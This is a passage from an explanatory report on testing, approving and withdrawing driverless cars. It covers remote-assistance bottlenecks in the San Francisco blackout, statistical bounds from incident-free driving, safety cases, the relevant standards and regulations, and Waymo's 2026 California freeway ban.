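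The form of the question also contributed, because a single wrong "No" was enough to let the car proceed. A safer design would apply the levels of authority to people as well. An assistant's instruction to wait could take effect immediately, while permission to pass something that might be a school bus would require a second person's agreement or a clear view of folded stop arms. Some cars would wait longer than necessary, but that matters far less than the safety of children crossing the road.

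An assistant may also fail to respond. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told the senator that the lorry then carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. This works for one lorry with a broken connection but is less reassuring when hundreds of vehicles in the same streets lose assistance.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these requests out of caution when its fleet was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests piled up and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

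Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first few hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Its cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to collect it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it is an upper limit on the stops that dark signals caused.

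San Francisco's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

A small calculation shows how quickly such a system can clog. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can give 40 answers a minute. If each car normally asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and the staff have time to spare. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving. With *N* cars, *c* answers per minute and *t* minutes of driving between requests, the average wait settles at about

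*N* / *c* − *t* = 800 / 40 − 10 = 10 minutes

Each car then spends as long waiting as driving, and at any moment about 400 cars are stopped. These numbers are invented, but they show why staffing for average demand fails when one event affects every car.

The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as it began. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules that require backup remote operations. More staff would have shortened the queue but not solved every problem. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk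 in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't reach a remote assistant even when one is free. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, as Stanford CIS observes, so staff who helped each car separately could clear one and find that it had nowhere to go.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there request confirmation less often. This restores some of the authority that the cars lost when they had to request confirmation. That seems reasonable at a dark junction, where the rule is clear and the cars mostly followed it without help. Reducing confirmation requests around school buses would be riskier.

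Before release, a developer can simulate a fleet, leave all its requests for help unanswered for half an hour, and record where the cars wait. Cars have coped if they pull in at the kerb and leave room for a fire engine. Any that wait in the middle of a junction need either a better fallback or permission to make more decisions without help.

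## Assembling the evidence for release and withdrawal

Somebody has to decide whether a car that has done well in these tests may go on the road, where it may drive, and what would lead to its withdrawal. No kind of testing is both harmless and fully realistic, so developers usually begin where nobody can get hurt and move towards public traffic in steps. Each step puts people at more risk than the last, so it needs stronger evidence from the earlier steps.

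### From simulation to limited release

In simulation, a tester can run the cyclist scene thousands of times overnight, with a lorry approaching in some runs and a bend hiding the road in others. No other stage can test a car on hundreds of versions of a situation that a fleet encounters once a year, but simulation can test only what somebody has built into the simulator.

Closed-course tests put the real car, with its own cameras and brakes, through staged scenes, such as a child-sized dummy sliding out from behind a van or an actor crossing slowly in front of the bonnet. These tests can expose faults in perception and timing that don't show up in a simulator. However, they are slow to run and cover only the situations that testers think to stage.

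The model can then run in shadow mode, where it receives live images and makes plans while a human does all the driving. Cai and colleagues tested their rule-retrieval system on the road this way. Shadow mode exposes the model to real street conditions, and the software can record every moment when the model's plan differs from what the driver did.

Its weakness is that nobody finds out what the model's plan would have led to. If the model would have crept towards a slow pedestrian but the human driver waited for her, nobody sees whether she would have had to step back. The driver's choice also isn't a reliable standard for judging the model. If the driver passes someone waiting at the kerb and the model would have done the same, the software records no difference and nobody reviews the scene.

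In supervised road tests, the model drives and a trained person takes over when necessary. A careful safety driver takes over early, so the test doesn't show what the model would have done in the most informative seconds, and the tester has to reconstruct them in simulation. The number of takeovers also depends on how cautious the drivers are and which streets they choose. California published companies' takeover reports for years, although the state's Department of Motor Vehicles notes that they were not designed for comparison. The state dropped these reports in April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

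A limited release puts a few cars into service without a driver, on roads and at hours the developer chooses. It is the first test of the whole system, including the fallback and the remote staff, and the first stage at which nobody in the car can catch a mistake. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo expands to new places through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads.

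Testers learn more from each stage of testing if they first write down a prediction based on the previous stage's results. Suppose the simulated car stops at least 3 metres short of a crossing in 95% of runs. If the real car does so in only 70% of runs on the track, testers should also trust the simulator less for scenes that are too dangerous to recreate there.

### The gap between simulation and road

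A simulator can differ from the road in its images, in how the car responds to steering and braking, and in how other people behave. Unfamiliar images can mislead these models, as apparently happened when Alpamayo 1.5 described animals that weren't there. The simulator paused for SteerVLA, but real traffic won't pause for a slow model.

The usual way to measure the gap is to rebuild recorded drives in the simulator and compare the car's behaviour in both. Regulators now expect similar checks. The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes guidance that explains, with examples, how to apply the rules, including those on simulation.

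A simulator's good match with recordings of ordinary traffic is weak evidence that it is accurate in rare situations, because there are fewer recordings of those to check it against. A developer may have thousands of recordings of braking on wet asphalt but none of a school bus broken down on a tram crossing.

Simulated people are the hardest part of a simulator to check. Its designers have to guess how pedestrians react to a car with nobody at the wheel, or copy their reactions to human drivers, who nod and wave. A test of whether the car hurries people depends heavily on these simulated reactions. The best available check is to repeat some of the scenes on a closed course with actors who don't know what the car will do.

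### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with some situation, and the encounters are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 encounters without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%, because a higher rate would produce no failures in 300 encounters less than one time in twenty. If there is one failure in the 300, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of encounters, or 1.6%.

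Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is more than enough to measure common events, but a situation that arises once per million miles would have come up only about 270 times. The table gives the best bound that a perfect record could support at different distances:

| Driving | Expected encounters | Upper bound on the failure rate |
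|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles, California's minimum before a car may test without a driver | 0.05 | None, since the car would probably never meet the situation |
| 9 million miles, all companies' testing in California in a year | 9 | 28% |
| 270 million miles, Waymo's driverless total | 270 | 1.1% |
| 30 billion miles | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The approximation 3 / *n* is too rough for as few as nine encounters, so the second bound comes from the exact equation. The California figures are from the State Assembly's overview. Many companies with different systems drove the nine million miles, so no single developer could claim even the 28% bound.

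Whether a bound of 1.1% is good enough depends on how serious the harm is. It might be acceptable for a car that sometimes waits too long at a barrier, but not for one that sometimes drives into a road crew.

Software updates weaken even this bound, because the 270 encounters are spread across many versions. If the current version has driven 20 million miles, it has met the situation about 20 times, and a perfect record then supports an upper bound of about 14% on its failure rate. Some older evidence may still count if the update didn't change the relevant parts of the software, but someone has to make the case that it didn't. This is difficult with one large neural network, because retraining it on roadworks may also change how it treats cyclists.

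Encounters are also rarely independent. Ten cars that pass the same roadworks in one night face the same cones, the same lighting and the same software, so if one gets it right, the others probably will too. A standard correction for such clusters is

*n*_effective = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of encounters in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. If the 270 encounters came from 27 sites, with ten at each and a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 49 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.1% to 6%. The correction is only approximate here, and a record without failures can't reveal the correlation because all its outcomes are the same. The tester has to assume a value and defend it.

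The same rule limits what simulation can add. Suppose a car passes 10,000 varied simulated scenes without failing, which puts its failure rate in the simulator below 0.03%. The tester then stages 60 of those scenes, picked at random, on a track, and the car passes them all. The chance that the car would fail on the track in a scene it passed in simulation is at most about 3/60, or 5%. The real failure rate can be as high as the two bounds combined, so the tester can claim only that it is at most about 5% on the road. More track runs would lower that bound, but more simulated runs would hardly change it.

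### Building a safety case

No driving record can show by itself that a system is safe in rare situations, so developers have to combine different kinds of evidence. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides this claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Good safety cases also list the doubts that would defeat a claim if confirmed.

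Take the claim that, on city streets in dry daylight, the car crosses a solid line to pass a cyclist only where local law allows it and the car can see enough empty road. This table gives four parts of the argument, with invented evidence:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: the car stays behind when the view is too short | No wrong crossing in 3,000 simulated runs and 60 track runs | The simulator makes oncoming cars visible earlier than the real cameras do |
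| Coherence: investigators can rely on the reasoning traces | Reversing the stated decision changes the path as predicted | The path stays the same when the trace changes |
| Reason-responsiveness: an approaching lorry keeps the car in its lane | Large fall in crossings across 30 wordings, none for a blue car | The fall disappears when the model may write longer explanations |
| Fairness: every cyclist gets the same minimum clearance | Same clearance in scenes that differ only in the cyclist's sex or skin tone | The cameras detect some cyclists later in low sun |

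The doubt about longer explanations is realistic, since the limit on explanation length changed how GPT-4.1 responded to an oncoming car in Suryana and colleagues' tests. A developer who tested a model with short explanations and later lifted the limit would no longer have valid evidence for that part of the claim, even though the road and the stated priorities were the same.

A developer who argues from the car's behaviour alone can leave out the coherence row, but not the other three. A strong result for competence can't make up for a weak one for fairness, because the people who would get less room don't benefit from the good average.

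Supporters like safety cases because they suit new technology. Developers soon train for a fixed test, such as stopping for a dummy at 50 kilometres an hour, and the test can't cover designs that nobody imagined when it was written. Critics reply that a developer making a safety case has an interest in selling the car. The standard cautionary example is Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people. He found that the people who compiled the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and treated the work as a paper exercise.

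An independent reviewer assigned to find defeating doubts is a partial remedy. If the system is a language model, the reviewer needs access to it, because many of the doubts in the table can be settled only by running new tests.

### What the standards ask

Three industry standards describe this work in more detail. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken, for instance when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards, look for unknown ones, set criteria for how much risk may remain, and keep monitoring after release. Estimating unseen kinds of event is one way to judge progress in the search for unknown hazards.

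ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls on developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, to manage training and test data as carefully as software, and to build an argument that the component meets its requirements. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology.

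All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and they leave the moral question to the developer. ISO's vehicle safety standards define an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable under society's moral concepts, but they don't explain how to work out what those concepts imply for a vehicle behind a cyclist. None of the three prescribes a test of a language model's stated reasons, although a developer who relies on those reasons would have to justify it.

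### What the law requires

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a regulation based on a safety case and an audited safety management system. Manufacturers must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and road trials, and must report on their vehicles after release. The vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and obey the applicable traffic rules.

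The rules avoid what the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls a "single, bright-line performance metric". According to a report of the March 2026 negotiations, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Much therefore depends on how well the authorities that read these safety cases understand the technology.

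A UN vote doesn't by itself change what is legal on any road. The EU adopts UN vehicle regulations either as requirements for approval or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission, 2025). The United States doesn't take part in the UN's vehicle approval system, so there is a companion text with similar requirements for countries like it.

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles comes closest to putting moral content into law. It forbids a system to weigh people by personal characteristics when a danger to life is unavoidable, or to prioritize people inside the car over those outside. German law has included the first ban since 2021. Both bans concern emergencies, so they don't cover a car that regularly leaves some pedestrians waiting longer than others.

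Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. The safety standard could cover everyday behaviour, since British law already makes it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for others. But nobody has yet had to work out how an approval body would test whether a car drives considerately.

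US federal law does not require approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, which mostly concern equipment. The regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports and can demand a recall when it finds a defect. States decide who may operate driverless cars. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. Since April 2026, it has required companies to complete a minimum test distance before they can advance to the next permit.

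China allows cars with automated driving on its roads through a pilot programme that began in 2023. In December 2025, it approved the first two Level 3 models, which drive themselves on set roads and at limited speeds but need a person who can take over. Its science ministry's 2025 ethics guideline for developers is advisory and isn't a condition of approval. China also endorsed the new UN regulation.

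None of these laws appears to require a test of moral judgement or an examination of a language model's reasoning. Connected Automated Driving's summary of the UN regulation mentions neither, nor does the State Assembly's account of California's rules. An authority that receives a safety case could still ask for either. If a developer argues that its car handles unseen situations because a language model reasons about them, the authority can reasonably demand evidence for that claim.

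### Waymo's crash record and the California freeway ban

Events in California in November 2026 tested how much Waymo's very good safety record is worth when its cars keep failing in one kind of situation. In September, Waymo reported that its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply roughly 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Loupia notes that the difference was even larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

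An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

Waymo began offering freeway (motorway) rides to the public in late 2025. In April and May 2026, 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area led it to recall 3,871 vehicles (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. By 29 July it was starting them again (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

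The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a later recall list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

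Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three of the cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman stressed that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it kept its service on ordinary streets and continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

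Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the fix for the second problem on 6 November.

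Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. None of these accounts identifies a language model as a cause. Waymo has said that its model can supply the driving software with a hint when an officer is using hand signals, but it hasn't disclosed whether the model played any part here. The episode is therefore evidence about rare situations in general, not about how well language models handle them.

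The crash record couldn't settle the matter because it would still have looked excellent if two dozen people had been hurt in the same avoidable way. The two closed-lane recalls list 24 incidents between them. If every one had injured a worker, and all 24 were added to Waymo's total, its injury crashes would have risen from about 185 to 209, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 80%.

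The 24 incidents also don't establish a failure rate, because Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly. The three cars near Burlingame count as little more than one trial, since they probably made the same mistake at the same closure.

One objection to the ban is that it may itself cause harm. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do, so pushing trips back to human drivers could injure more people than the closed-lane incidents did. The objection has some force, but the figures come mostly from city streets and may not hold on freeways. Road workers also have a particular claim to protection, because they get no benefit from a robotaxi ride and a closed lane is supposed to be the one place on a freeway where they can work without watching for cars.

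The ban was at least narrower than the old rules would have allowed. Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal option was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in 2023, the department had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. Under the new rules, it can limit the number of cars and the roads, hours and weather in which they drive, or require a person on board. It could therefore restrict driving on freeways without restricting it on streets, where most of the good record comes from.

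### Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

Cars in a construction zone are easy to notice, and a driver on I-280 filmed the encounter with the highway patrol. After release, a developer has to search for failures that have no such witnesses.

California's new reporting rules provide some of this evidence. Companies that test driverless cars or run them commercially must report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must also say whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. Companies with testing permits must report hard braking as well, defined as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

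The braking rule applies only on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more, so it misses most streets where people cross on foot. It also misses cars that hurry pedestrians, because they don't brake hard. A developer could catch this behaviour by measuring how close its cars come to people who are still crossing and how long different people wait at the kerb. Reviewers should also watch a random sample of ordinary footage, because automatic alarms detect only what somebody has defined in advance.

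Police in California can now issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger. According to the State Assembly's overview, the rules set no penalty and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violations.

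An update needs the same tests as a new car, at least for every claim it could affect. One change made Waymo's cars move off beside stopped school buses, though it was not meant to alter how they treated children. A tester should rerun each family of scenes on the old and new versions and examine every scene in which the decision changed, even if the average improved. Some scenes should be new each time, so that the developer can't fit the car to the test.

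A short period without incidents after an update doesn't show that the update worked. Waymo had eight closed-lane incidents in the 37 days up to its November update, about one every 4.6 days. If the update had changed nothing, there would still be about a 50% chance of three days without an incident. Ruling out an unchanged rate with 95% confidence would take two weeks without an incident, and establishing a tenfold improvement would take four and a half months. Counting several cars at one closure as a single event would lengthen both periods. Tests on a closed course can show sooner whether an update works, without putting anyone at risk.

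Criteria for withdrawal work best if the developer and the regulator agree on them before release, when nobody yet has passengers to disappoint. A set of them might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The car does something dangerous that the safety case ruled out | Withdraw it from that kind of road or situation the same day |
| The same failure returns after a fix | Keep the restriction until new tests support the next fix |
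| A retest reverses an earlier result | Restore the previous version or take that decision away from the model |
| Failures exceed the predicted rate | Reduce the fleet or put a person on board while engineers look for the cause |
| The company withholds or misrepresents evidence | Stop all driverless operation |

The last response has to be the broadest, because every other part of the argument depends on data from the company. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit in 2023 after claims that the company had paused a video of its collision with a pedestrian before the part where the car dragged her. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

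Conditions for return matter as much as those for withdrawal. Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department hasn't announced a numerical threshold. If Waymo's supervised test cars handled 300 different closures without a mistake, the failure rate would probably be below 1%. But if the fleet passes 50 closures a night, a 1% rate would put a car into a work zone every other night on average.

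To show that this would happen no more than once a year, Waymo would need about 55,000 encounters without a failure, far more than supervised testing could provide. The case would have to depend partly on a simpler safeguard, such as live closure data from road authorities that keeps the cars off an affected stretch however their cameras and models interpret the cones.
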